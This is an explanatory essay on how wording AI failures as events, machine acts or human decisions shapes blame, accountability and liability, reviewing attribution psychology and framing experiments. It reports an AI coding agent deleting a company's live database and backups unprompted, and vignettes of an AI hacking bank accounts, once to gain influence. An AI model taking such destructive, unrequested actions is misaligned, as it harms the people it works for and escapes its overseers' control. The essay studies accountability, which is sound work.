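# How describing AI failures as impersonal events affects accountability and the correction of errors

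## What does it mean to describe an AI failure as an impersonal event?

When an AI system causes harm, people can describe the failure as something that happened, something the system did, or the result of choices its makers and operators made. Each description draws attention to a different cause, and beliefs about the cause affect decisions about whom to blame, who owes an explanation, who pays and what to repair. Psychologists have studied how people explain other people's failures since the mid-twentieth century. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1980s about language that leaves the programmer out of a software error. The argument has become more pressing now that AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, because "the AI did it" sounds to many people like a full explanation.

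### One deletion, three descriptions

In an invented case, a small firm keeps its customer records in an online database. One of its engineers asks an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little step-by-step instruction, to fix a login fault. The agent comes across a password that lets it delete storage and runs a command that erases the customer database. The firm now has to explain the loss to its customers.

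A company whose AI agent deleted customer data could write "customer data was lost in an outage". This is event framing, which describes the failure as something that happened, without attributing it to anyone. The company could also write "the AI agent deleted the data", which is machine-agent framing and presents the failure as the system's own act. Or it could write "we gave an untested agent the right to delete", which is decision framing and traces the failure to somebody's choice. The outage sentence also has agentless wording, meaning grammar that leaves out who acted, but event framing doesn't require this. "A glitch wiped the records" is event framing too, because its grammatical subject is a glitch rather than someone who acted.

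All of these sentences can be true together. The service went down and took the records with it, the agent issued the command, and the firm left the password within reach of a tool it had never tested. But they lead to different repairs. A manager who hears only about an outage will probably buy better backups. A manager who hears that the agent deleted the data may switch to a rival agent and leave it with the same password. Decision framing leads most directly to the password and to whoever approved it, but a firm focused on who approved what may never store a second copy elsewhere, which would have saved the records whatever deleted them.

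In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, used clear machine-agent framing when he wrote that the agent had met an obstacle and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to delete a storage volume. Yet he put more of the blame on Railway, whose system accepted destructive commands without confirmation and kept backups on the same volume as the original data. Some readers who commented on the article blamed Crane's firm for letting an agent near live data, while another insisted that the AI had caused the loss by acting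 without being told to. Baba Aissa's *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (2026) also reported that people online blamed Crane. People can therefore agree that somebody's decision was at fault and still disagree about whose decision it was.

The developer is the person or company that designs and builds the AI system. The deployer is the organization that uses the system on others or offers it to them. The user is the person who operates it. In the invented case, the agent's maker is the developer, the firm is the deployer and the engineer is the user. These roles are harder to assign in real cases. Anthropic built the model that PocketOS relied on, another company built the tool around it, and Railway, which Crane blamed most, was not the agent's developer, deployer or user.

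### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

The question "Who is responsible for the lost records?" can mean several things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causality. Much confusion about AI failures comes from answering a question about one of these and treating the others as settled.

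A cause is anything that helped bring about the loss, such as the delete command, the stray password or the missing second copy. Blame requires more than causing the loss. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, on which people are to blame for a harm when they caused it and their action was faulty. The engineer who typed an ordinary request helped cause the loss but may be blameless.

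Accountability means having to explain the harm and put it right. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. For the invented firm, the forum might be its customers, a data-protection authority or a journalist. An actor can be accountable without being blameworthy. A chief executive who never heard of the agent may still have to answer for it because of their position.

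Liability is the legal duty to compensate the victim. It often follows blame, but strict liability deliberately removes that link by making defendants liable for harm without proof that they were careless. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, match each role to a branch of existing law: product liability for developers, negligence for the institutions that deploy a system, and contributory negligence for users, which reduces or bars a claim when the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the harm. They also treat public blame of AI as a signal of where a system has failed.

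Event framing seems to be evasive less often than its critics suggest. Suppose the firm writes: "There was an outage. We are rebuilding your records, we will pay for your losses, and we will publish what went wrong." The first sentence doesn't say who caused the outage, but the firm goes on to accept accountability and offer compensation. If "there was an outage" is the whole message, readers can easily mistake a statement about cause for a finding that nobody was at fault. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the alleged case in which an AI system does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. A short account of a failure can give the impression of such a gap where there is none.

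### How people sort causes

Psychologists call a judgment about what or who caused an outcome an attribution. The psychologist Fritz Heider laid the foundations of the field in 1958 with *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*, which separates personal from impersonal causality. As Malle and Ickes (2000) explain in *Fritz Heider*, causality is personal when someone brings about an effect intentionally and impersonal when nobody intends the effect, even if a person is involved. For example, sadness at the thought of a dead brother is impersonal in Heider's sense, although it arises inside a person. Malle and Ickes write that most later researchers misread the distinction as one between causes in the person and causes in the situation.

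On that definition, the loss of the database is impersonal even under decision framing. The firm gave the agent its access, perhaps deliberately, but nobody there meant to lose the records. Calling an AI failure "impersonal" can therefore mean that nobody intended the harm, which is usually true, or that nobody's conduct produced it, which is usually false. A speaker who begins with the first claim can end up implying the second without ever asserting it.

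Machine-agent framing, by contrast, makes the failure sound like something the machine did as a person would. People readily describe things this way. In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel showed subjects a film of moving geometric figures, and almost all the subjects described the figures as agents that loved, fought and made up. Malle and Ickes caution that Heider had planned the film with two shapes as a pair of lovers and a third as a bully, so the subjects were partly recognizing a story he had put there. The same caution applies to AI products that developers design to converse like people.

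Heider also distinguished asking why someone did something from asking why an outcome occurred, and thought that the American psychologist Bernard Weiner had developed the theory of outcomes well. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, argues that people compare causes along three dimensions. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person who succeeded or failed. Stability is whether the cause lasts. For example, someone who rows across a lake may credit the lake's narrowness, which is constant, or the wind, which can change. Controllability is whether someone could have prevented or changed the cause. A pupil's lack of mathematical aptitude and laziness are both internal and may both last, but people regard only the laziness as under the pupil's control.

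If people think a cause is stable, meaning that it will persist, they expect the same outcome again. Weiner cites a study of faulty products in which customers who blamed a bad company expected more trouble and wanted their money back, while those who blamed one bad shipment were content with an exchange.

On Weiner's account, people get angry when they attribute a harm they have suffered to something another person could have controlled, and they feel pity when the cause was beyond that person's control. This is why they punish lack of effort but not lack of ability. In a survey by James Averill that Weiner cites, 59% of the episodes that had made people angry involved an act they considered voluntary and unjustified, and another 28% involved a potentially avoidable accident, such as one due to negligence. Anger therefore does not require intent. Weiner's example is a speeding driver who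 kills a pedestrian without meaning to, but who should have controlled the speed. People take this into account when they make excuses. Someone who has missed a dinner is more likely to mention a flat tyre than a decision to stay in and watch television, and children as young as five understand this tactic.

The three descriptions of the lost database can be placed on these dimensions, taking the firm as the party that failed.

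| Description | Locus | Stability | Controllability | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Data was lost in an outage" | Outside the firm | Low: a passing fault | Low | Little anger; little expectation of a repeat |
| "The agent deleted it" | In the machine, outside the staff | Low for a one-off slip, high for a habit of the model | Depends on whether the hearer thinks someone could have restrained it | Anger, if any, with an uncertain target |
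| "We gave an untested agent the right to delete" | Inside the firm | High if this is how the firm works, low if it was one lapse | High | Anger at the firm and a wish to punish it |

The outage sentence thus resembles the flat tyre, but unlike the flat tyre it also gives a customer who believes that the cause has passed no reason to ask the firm to change anything. Weiner stresses, however, that people differ in how they classify a given cause. A customer may read the sentence as describing something like bad weather, while an engineer who knows that a second copy would have prevented the loss will read it as describing a controllable failure. If that is right, describing failures as events should soothe outsiders more than experts.

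These placements are predictions. Most of Weiner's evidence came from exams and other achievement settings, often with students judging hypothetical cases, and Weiner warned that the links between causes and emotions are common but don't always hold. Weiner, who developed the theory, calls its main findings "definitively replicable" in a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*. A pupil who did not study is also a much simpler target for anger than an AI system and the chain of companies behind it.

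### From "bugs" to barriers

The complaint that computing's vocabulary hides who made a mistake is older than today's AI. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed that programmers stop saying "bug" and say "error", which "squarely puts the blame where it belongs", with the programmer who made it. He thought the image of a bug that sneaked in while nobody was looking was dishonest. He also expected the new word to change standards, because people would have to call a program with an error wrong, when they had accepted a program with one bug as "almost correct".

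Dijkstra next proposed fining people who described programs in human terms, but for a different reason. He thought such language made people reason badly, because they imagined the program as a person acting step by step when they should be proving things about its text. He did not complain that talk of programs "wanting" or "knowing" things shields the programmer. He thus objected to describing failures as events because it was dishonest, and to describing programs as agents because it got in the way of clear thinking.

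According to the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker slang that Wheeler (2013) quotes, a hacker who says the code "got confused" really means that he was confused when he wrote it. Saying "it" instead of "I" gives him "some analytical distance" and lets him examine the mistake calmly, without denying that it is his. That seems a fair defence of how programmers talk among themselves, where everyone knows who wrote the code. It is a much weaker defence of a company's notice to its customers, who cannot tell which person "it" stands for.

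In the mid-1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum turned such complaints into a general account of why nobody takes responsibility when computers do harm. She named four barriers to accountability, which she revisited with Cooper and other colleagues in the 2022 article. "Many hands" is the difficulty of finding who is at fault when no single person controls all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and hardware may also fail. Nissenbaum defines "bugs", Dijkstra's target, more widely than he did, as errors in modelling, design and coding that developers present as natural hazards of any large system. "The computer as scapegoat" is the habit of blaming the machine, after which people look less hard for the humans responsible. "Ownership without liability" is the practice of claiming strong property rights in software while disclaiming, in the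 licence, any duty to pay for the damage it does.

Each barrier blocks redress in a different way. The problem of many hands obscures who caused the harm, and calling errors "bugs" obscures whether anyone was at fault. Scapegoating blames a machine, which cannot answer for the harm, instead of a person who can. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Ownership without liability lets a party decline to pay even when it has been identified. Event framing relies mainly on the "bugs" barrier, and machine-agent framing relies mainly on scapegoating. Decision framing runs into the problem of many hands, since a firm that sincerely wants to name the decision behind a failure may find many decisions spread across several companies.

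People blamed computers for errors before chatbots existed. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students, a small group but one that knew how computers work. Of these students, 83% attributed decisions or intentions to computers, and 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr argues that the humanizing vocabulary of current AI, such as "hallucinating" and "companions", makes it even easier for the people who build these systems to avoid responsibility.

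Machine learning has made the "bug" excuse more plausible. In 1996 Nissenbaum could treat it as largely a way to avoid blame, but a system that learns statistical patterns from data will make some mistakes however carefully people build it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. When it misses a tumour, its developers can say that the miss falls within the expected 6%. That is true, but it leaves out that people chose the model, decided what error rate to accept and released the product. Cooper and colleagues also point out that as tools and norms improve, a fault once considered inevitable starts to look like negligence. One reader who commented on the PocketOS deletion made the same point, writing that coding with AI agents had been around long enough that the founder must have read similar stories.

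## Does the wording of an account change whom people blame?

Dijkstra expected programmers to raise their standards once they had to say "error" instead of "bug". Psychologists can test whether wording alone has an effect by giving two groups of people accounts of the same incident that differ only in grammar or vocabulary. When a person has caused an accident or killed someone, agentless wording reduces the blame readers put on that person, usually by a modest amount. There is less evidence on AI, and it is mixed. Most of it concerns general descriptions of AI systems rather than accounts of a failure.

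### Accidents with and without an agent

The best-known experiments are in Fausey and Boroditsky's *How much for a transitive?* (2010), in which 236 Stanford students read a short story about a Mrs Smith, who stands up after dinner in a restaurant and starts a fire. In the agentive version, she flops her napkin on a candle, ignites it, topples the candle and overturns the table. In the agentless version, the napkin flops and ignites, the candle topples and the table overturns. Both versions mention Mrs Smith and use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. "The napkin ignited" is in the active voice, like "she ignited the napkin", but its verb takes no object and leaves no place for the person who ignited it.

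Students who read the agentive version rated Mrs Smith's blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who read the agentless version rated it at 4.01. The fire had cost the restaurant $1,500. On average, readers of the agentive version wanted her to pay $935 of it, 36% more than the $689 chosen by readers of the agentless version.

The wording seems to affect the sum people name directly, not only by changing how much they blame someone. Fausey and Boroditsky gave the same stories to another 179 students, added an independent panel's rating of Mrs Smith's blame (1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8), and asked them only to name a sum. The agentive wording still raised it from $578 to $731. This suggests that wording can also sway people who set damages after someone else has decided who was at fault, since they are in roughly the same position as these students.

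The students knew only what they had read about the fire, so Fausey and Boroditsky turned to an event that most Americans knew, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Of the 589 people who took part online, 97% had heard of the incident and 68% had seen the footage. In the agentive account, Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice", while in the agentless one the snap unfastened and the bodice tore. Some participants only read an account, and others also watched the last six seconds of the show, before or after reading. They then divided the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance.

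Timberlake's share of the blame was 38.8% after the agentive account and 30.5% after the agentless one. Watching the video did not detectably weaken the effect. Participants also wanted to fine him more after the agentive account, on average about $89,000 compared with $58,000, although more than half of all answers were zero.

Jackson's share of the blame did not depend on the wording. The agentless account shifted blame from Timberlake to chance, whose share rose from 33.9% to 42.9%. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring event framing, because it shows that readers of the agentless account were more inclined to think the incident had just happened.

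The English results have held up. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated both napkin experiments with a large American sample and confirmed the findings. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, also found effects on blame and liability among undergraduates. With Croatian students, however, Tonković and colleagues found a smaller effect on blame and no effect on the sum to be paid. Languages differ in how readily their speakers leave out the agent, so a sentence that sounds evasive in one may sound ordinary in another. Fausey and Boroditsky cite a Californian case in which a Spanish-speaking defendant's "se me cayó", roughly "to me it happened that she fell", was translated for the court as "I dropped her".

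Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether wording shapes judgment or judgment shapes wording. In the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 77% of the cases described with "burned it" and 57% of those described with "it burned". But witnesses may have used agentive language about defendants who were more clearly guilty. *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, by Zhou, Smith and Lee, has the same limitation. It studied over 22,000 posts on a forum whose users judge whether the writer was in the wrong, and found that writers' use of the passive voice about themselves varied with the forum's verdict. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and described it in their own words. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more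 likely to choose agentive verbs, which suggests that judgment influences wording.

If people tend to write "she ignited the napkin" when they think she was at fault, a reader who takes the phrase as a hint of fault isn't irrational. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge this possibility. It matters for AI because such a hint is only as reliable as the person giving it. Readers have no reason to distrust the anonymous narrator of a story about a napkin, but they may well distrust a company explaining its own failure.

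### Police killings and traffic crashes

News reports are a more realistic test, and researchers can use them to study punishment and reform as well as blame. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 470,000 sentences about killings from American television news between 2013 and 2019. It looked for four kinds of wording that can obscure who did what: the passive ("a man was killed by a police officer"), the passive with no agent ("a man was killed"), the intransitive verb ("a man died") and the noun in place of a verb ("officer-involved shooting"). At least one appeared in 35.6% of stories about police killings, compared with 28.8% of stories that identified a civilian suspect in a killing. The gap was wider in the opening sentences.

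Moreno-Medina and colleagues then ran an experiment with 2,402 people, each of whom read a short story based on a real police killing. The plainest version began "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man on Friday night". Another gave the same information in the passive voice, and the other two said that the man "was killed" or "died" in "an officer-involved shooting". Compared with the plain version, the two "officer-involved" versions reduced the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13%. Support for punishment by the police department fell by 7% and support for legal penalties by 8%. Readers also divided a possible $100 donation between a group working for police reform and one concerned with officers' well-being, and those who read the "officer-involved" versions allotted about $2.50 less to the reform group.

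The passive alone did not significantly change judgments of responsibility or penalties. Readers seem to blame the officer about as much wherever the officer appears in the sentence, but they become more lenient when the sentence doesn't name the officer as the killer. Advice to avoid the passive may therefore address the wrong problem.

At the end, participants retold the story in their own words. Among readers of the plain version, 92% said that the police officer had killed or shot the man. The share was almost the same among readers of "was killed in an officer-involved shooting", so they had understood what happened and still judged the officer more leniently. Among readers of "died in an officer-involved shooting", the share was 16 points lower. Some of them seem to have missed that the officer killed the man, or at least did not think it worth repeating.

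Traffic reports can name the car instead of its driver. "A pedestrian was hit by a car" resembles machine-agent framing, since it makes the machine the doer and leaves out the person in control. Tara Goddard and three colleagues tested such wording in 2019. *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020) summarizes their experiment, in which 999 people each read one of three reports of an invented crash. The report in the usual newspaper style was headed "Pedestrian struck and killed on east side" and called the crash an accident. A driver-focused report, headed "Driver hits, kills pedestrian on east side", reduced blame for the victim by 30%.

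That figure overstates the effect of wording alone, because the usual-style report also mentioned that the pedestrian was wearing dark clothing, and the driver-focused report did not. Readers could reasonably hold dark clothing against someone crossing a road at night.

The remaining report kept the focus on the driver and added that this was the city's eighth pedestrian death of the year, on a street with fast traffic and too few lights. According to Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, readers of this report shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road and were more likely to support lower speed limits and changes to street design.

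In *Language Matters* (2025), von Schneidemesser and Caviola repeated the experiment with 1,537 people in Germany but left out any mention of clothing. The driver-focused wording raised the driver's share of responsibility from 43.5% to 48.1% and lowered the pedestrian's from 48.9% to 44.4%. Slightly fewer readers wanted no penalty (18.1%, compared with 22.2%). The wording had no significant effect on support for policing, street redesign or a safety campaign aimed at pedestrians.

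A third German report added that drivers often broke the speed limit there and that the street had no pedestrian crossing, and it dropped the claim that the driver had overlooked the victim. Its readers assigned the pedestrian a smaller share of the responsibility, 33.2%, and 49% of them thought the driver should lose their licence, compared with 29.8% of those who read the usual style. Support for more police checks rose from 65.4% to 70.9%. Support for redesigning the street also rose, but not significantly.

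Von Schneidemesser and Caviola also let readers assign some responsibility to "other" causes and asked what they meant. With the usual style, about 65% of these answers concerned the weather, the light or other surroundings. The figure was 55% with the driver-focused wording and 26% with the added facts, as more readers named the road and its rules. Facts about the street thus did much more than grammar to discourage readers from seeing the crash as bad luck. If AI failures are similar, writing "our engineers gave the agent access" instead of "data was lost" may shift blame onto the engineers without making anyone more eager to change how the firm grants access. To encourage that change, the account would probably have to describe the conditions that made the failure likely.

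### AI as a tool or as an agent

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with machine learning for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. A Parisian art collective had selected, printed and marketed the picture, apparently using lightly adapted code by a young programmer, Robbie Barrat, who received none of the money. Christie's, however, said that an artificial intelligence had created the portrait. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) modelled two studies on the sale in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* The studies had almost 600 participants in all, according to the Max Planck Society's *When artificial intelligence creates art*.

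One of the studies measured how humanlike people thought such a system was. Those who rated it above the median assigned it more responsibility, an average of 4.75 compared with 3.03 for the rest. The link was stronger when the art had broken copyright law than when it had sold well.

The other study described the AI to some participants as a tool used by an artist, and to others as an AI artist that acted by itself. Participants who read the second description assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the human artist, as one would expect if describing a machine as an agent shields people. But they also assigned more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. When participants divided about $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, the second description likewise reduced the artist's share and increased the technologist's. Under both descriptions, participants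 still held the artist more responsible than any other human.

In an AI failure, the artist's closest counterpart is the user or deployer, and the technologist's is the developer. Calling the system an agent moved some of the human responsibility from the person who used it to the person who built it. If the same holds for failures, a firm that writes "the agent deleted the data" helps itself and hurts the agent's maker, because the sentence directs attention to the maker as well as to the machine.

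Technology Networks' *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of Epstein's co-authors, as saying that the point is particularly relevant when AI malfunctions and causes damage, as in a self-driving car accident. The study supports this only weakly, because the only harm it included was a copyright violation. Epstein and colleagues also concede that the agent description used humanlike language about the AI and portrayed it as taking independent actions. A reader who believes that a system acted independently may blame its user less for that reason, regardless of the wording.

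A larger experiment found no such shift. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited published articles about chatbots' underlying models and about recommendation systems to produce a humanlike and a plain version of each. Where a humanlike version said that nobody fully understands "how they think", the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading seven or eight pages, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. After exclusions, 815 people remained, 97 of whom had instead read unedited articles about the dangers of AI.

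Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and so can provide evidence that a change did nothing. Across the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured the wording having no effect on how people ranked any of the three parties. This is striking because the plain text on recommendation systems named the humans, saying that companies use the systems to influence what people buy, while the humanlike text said that the systems influence what people buy.

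This result doesn't settle whether the wording of an account of a failure changes whom people blame. The edited articles explained how AI works, and the harm scenarios that followed used the same neutral wording for everyone. Merging developer and deployer into one option would also have hidden any shift between them. Reading about AI's dangers didn't change how people ranked users and developers either, although it did change their views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing. People's views on responsibility may be firm, or a ranking of three parties may be too coarse to register small changes. A difference like the one in the napkin experiment, less than one point on a seven-point scale, would probably have left most rankings unchanged.

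An experiment that gives readers the same AI failure under event framing and decision framing would settle the matter. Non-exhaustive searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment, and none that swaps words such as "glitch", "hallucination" and "rogue" in a report of an AI error and measures blame. Critics have long objected to "hallucination", though, arguing that it suggests a machine that perceives things.

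Several recent works address related questions without testing whether the wording of an account changes whom people blame. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares styles of chatbot apology for errors by asking which one users prefer. Some of its participants thought that responsibility might lie with the code, the programmers or the company, so a machine's apology doesn't stop people from considering whether responsibility lies elsewhere. In one study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), every participant read the same description of an AI system that hacks bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that news articles almost always report a language model's text as something it "said" or "claimed", but does not test how this affects readers. A recent overview, *Anthropomorphism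 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that humanlike descriptions distort judgments of responsibility, but acknowledges that controlled research on the effects of such framing is still needed.

### Would the effect carry over to AI failures?

Three of the experiments on human conduct varied facts as well as wording, so they show how much each mattered.

| Experiment | Effect of wording | Effect of facts |
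|---|---|---|
| Fausey and Boroditsky, napkin fire with a panel's rating | Agentive wording added $153 to the sum owed | A panel rating of 7 instead of 1 added $549 |
| Moreno-Medina and colleagues, police killing | Not naming the officer as the killer cut moral responsibility by 9 points and support for legal penalties by 8% | Saying that the man was reportedly armed cut them by 9 points and 22% |
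| Von Schneidemesser and Caviola, traffic crash | Driver-focused wording added 4.6 points to the driver's share | Adding facts about the street and dropping the driver's excuse added another 6.7 points |

Wording is thus the weaker influence in most of these comparisons, but it still has some effect. It probably matters most when the facts leave a question open. For example, six seconds of video show that a costume tore and who was pulling at it, but not whether he meant to tear it. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found that wording had a larger effect when the story did not mention a weapon, although the difference could be due to chance.

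Event framing could affect blame more in AI cases than in the experiments, because AI failures leave many questions open. Few outsiders see the logs, and fewer could judge from them whether a firm had tested its system properly. It is also harder to work out who was involved when an account doesn't say. Anyone who reads that Mrs Smith's napkin ignited can work out whose napkin it was, but a customer who reads that "data was lost in an outage" may not know that the firm used an AI agent, let alone who made it or who gave it access. This resembles the "died in an officer-involved shooting" version, which fewer readers retold as a killing by the police.

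Distrust of the speaker could make the effect smaller. None of these experiments varied who gave the account, and readers who know that a company wrote the notice may take vague wording as a sign that the company is hiding something. Expertise might also weaken the effect, as Weiner's theory implies. The Super Bowl experiment shows that wording can still influence people who know an event well, but they knew it from watching the costume tear, which is different from knowing how costumes are made.

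Whether these shifts matter in practice depends on the decision. Participants in these studies gave quick, private answers with nothing at stake and heard no opposing account, whereas a court normally hears both sides. Judges may also doubt that grammar matters. In a 2008 dispute over the title of a California ballot measure, cited by Fausey and Boroditsky, a judge found "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs". An eight-point shift in blame would rarely decide a lawsuit, though it could decide a close one or change the size of a settlement.

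The risk seems greater where most people see only one version of events. In the police experiment, 73% of those who read the plain version used the active voice when they retold the story a few minutes later. The share was 35 points lower among those who read "died in an officer-involved shooting". Moreno-Medina and colleagues also compared television coverage of 60 police killings with the police departments' own statements. Coverage tended to be less clear about who had acted when the department's statement was less clear. If technology reporters rely on company statements in the same way, the company that first announces an AI failure may also choose the wording that most people hear.

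## When an AI system does harm, whom do people blame?

In experiments, people seldom forget the company when a machine does harm, though the company's choice of words would matter most if they did. Participants who can rate a developer or a deployer usually blame it heavily, and often more than the AI, but they blame the AI as well. When a story mentions no company, or when people comment on real failures in their own words, the machine gets more blame than any other single party.

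### An AI hacks a bank

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran five experiments on variations of one invented crime for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI considers several options and hacks hundreds of bank accounts, which costs the bank and its customers millions of dollars. In the first study, 50 people rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. Mean blame was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. Participants also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and had been better able to foresee them (67.9 against 38.1).

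This result doesn't clearly show that people blame the machine and forget its makers. The story never mentioned a developer, and Brown had made an innocent request, so the AI was the only party that had plainly done wrong. The story also strongly framed the AI as an agent that "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the accounts. Everyone read the same text, so the study can't show how much of the blame came from that wording.

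In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions. When Brown told the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank's accounts, he received more blame than the AI (87 against 47). When the AI chose the method, as in the first study, the AI received more blame than Brown (74 against 50). In the last version, the AI chose the goal as well. Brown had only told it that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence. The ratings hardly changed (73 for the AI and 49 for Brown).

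Participants blamed an AI that pursued power about as much as one that took a vague request too far, although the first sounds much more independent. Their blame seems to have depended on whether a human had ordered the crime. Brown's rating of 49 in the last version is odd because he hadn't asked the AI to do anything. He was the only human participants could rate, and some of them may have wanted a human to answer for the theft.

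People also treat an order to a machine differently from an order to a person. In an earlier experiment, where one person instigated a harmful act and another carried it out, participants generally saw the person who carried it out as the main cause. But when Brown ordered the AI to do the hacking, participants saw him as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse an order but see an AI as under its user's control.

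The third study swapped the roles: the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. Comparing it with the second study shows how much blame a human and an AI each receive in the same role.

| Part played in the theft | Mean blame if a human plays it | Mean blame if an AI plays it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank on that order | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
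| Chooses to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every part. They blamed the AI because it chose to steal, but they blamed a man who made the same choice even more. The AI's high score in the first study therefore doesn't mean that people hold machines to a harsher standard.

### A careless developer enters the story

The fourth study added the AI's developer, and 159 people rated all three parties. In the version where the AI chose the method, an investigation found that the developer had not tested the system's security properly. It also found that Brown had left the AI running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer said it expected users to supervise the system continuously. Mean blame was 82 for the developer, 68 for the AI and 36 for Brown. In the other version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI to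 beat its competitors despite discovering in testing that it could suggest attacks on banks. Mean blame in that version was 88 for Brown, 78 for the developer and 49 for the AI.

The developer was the most blamed party when nobody had ordered the crime, and a close second when somebody had. Participants blamed it about as much for neglecting tests as for ignoring their results, and its remark about supervision doesn't seem to have reduced its blame much. Once participants could blame a careless company, they blamed Brown, the user, about 13 points less than in the second study, even though the new story gave him a fault that he hadn't had before. The AI's blame did not fall significantly.

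This is good evidence against the idea that people overlook the developer whenever an AI acts on its own. Its weakness is that Carro and Lagnado wrote the developer's negligence into the story. The new version combined machine-agent framing with decision framing, and readers learned exactly which decisions had been bad. After a real failure, the public often doesn't know whether the developer tested the system.

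Carro and Lagnado also say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap. The ratings show that people who read such a story hold someone responsible, but ratings can't show that doing so is fair, which philosophers who worry about the gap dispute.

The fifth study left out the developer and divided the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, participants gave the tool a blame score of 79, the model 70 and Brown 28. Brown had scored 50 when the AI was a single system. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the tool and the model without lowering Brown's score. When Brown had ordered the hacking, dividing the AI did not significantly change his blame score.

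A company that explains a failure by listing the technical components involved might therefore reduce the blame on people, even if the explanation is accurate. This is a guess, because the only human in this study was a user who had asked for money and nothing more. A developer that had neglected its tests might not benefit from such an explanation.

### Companies that use AI on other people

Many AI systems make decisions about people who never chose to use them, such as job applicants and patients. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, described such cases to 1,153 people in three experiments. In the first, a software firm's AI rejects a job applicant named Taylor. In the other two, a hospital's AI classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient, and Taylor waits eight hours in the emergency room. Some participants read that a doctor then prescribed medication,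 and others that Taylor died. All participants rated the AI, its developer and its "user", meaning the firm or hospital that deployed it, from 0 to 6.

Whatever the outcome or the AI's stated reason, participants on average blamed both the deployer and the developer more than the AI. In the first hospital experiment, when the AI gave no reason, the blame ratings were 4.7 for the hospital, 4.3 for the developer and 3.6 for the AI. In one way, these results are stronger evidence than the bank study's, because the stories barely mentioned the developer and described no negligence on its part. Machine-agent framing didn't protect the companies from blame either. Some participants read a rejection email in which the firm wrote "Our hiring AI system has decided this", and they still blamed the firm more than its system.

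Lima and colleagues mainly tested whether an AI that explains its decisions makes it easier to hold humans responsible, as some scholars have hoped. An ordinary explanation, such as Taylor's lack of experience, did not change how much anyone was blamed. But when the AI gave a discriminatory explanation, rejecting Taylor "because you are a woman", blame rose from 3.5 to 5.3 for the developer and from 3.9 to 5.1 for the firm, while blame for the AI stayed about the same. The patient's death raised blame most for the hospital, from 4.4 to 5.2 in the first hospital experiment. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. The developer can shape how the system reasons, and the deployer decides where to use it.

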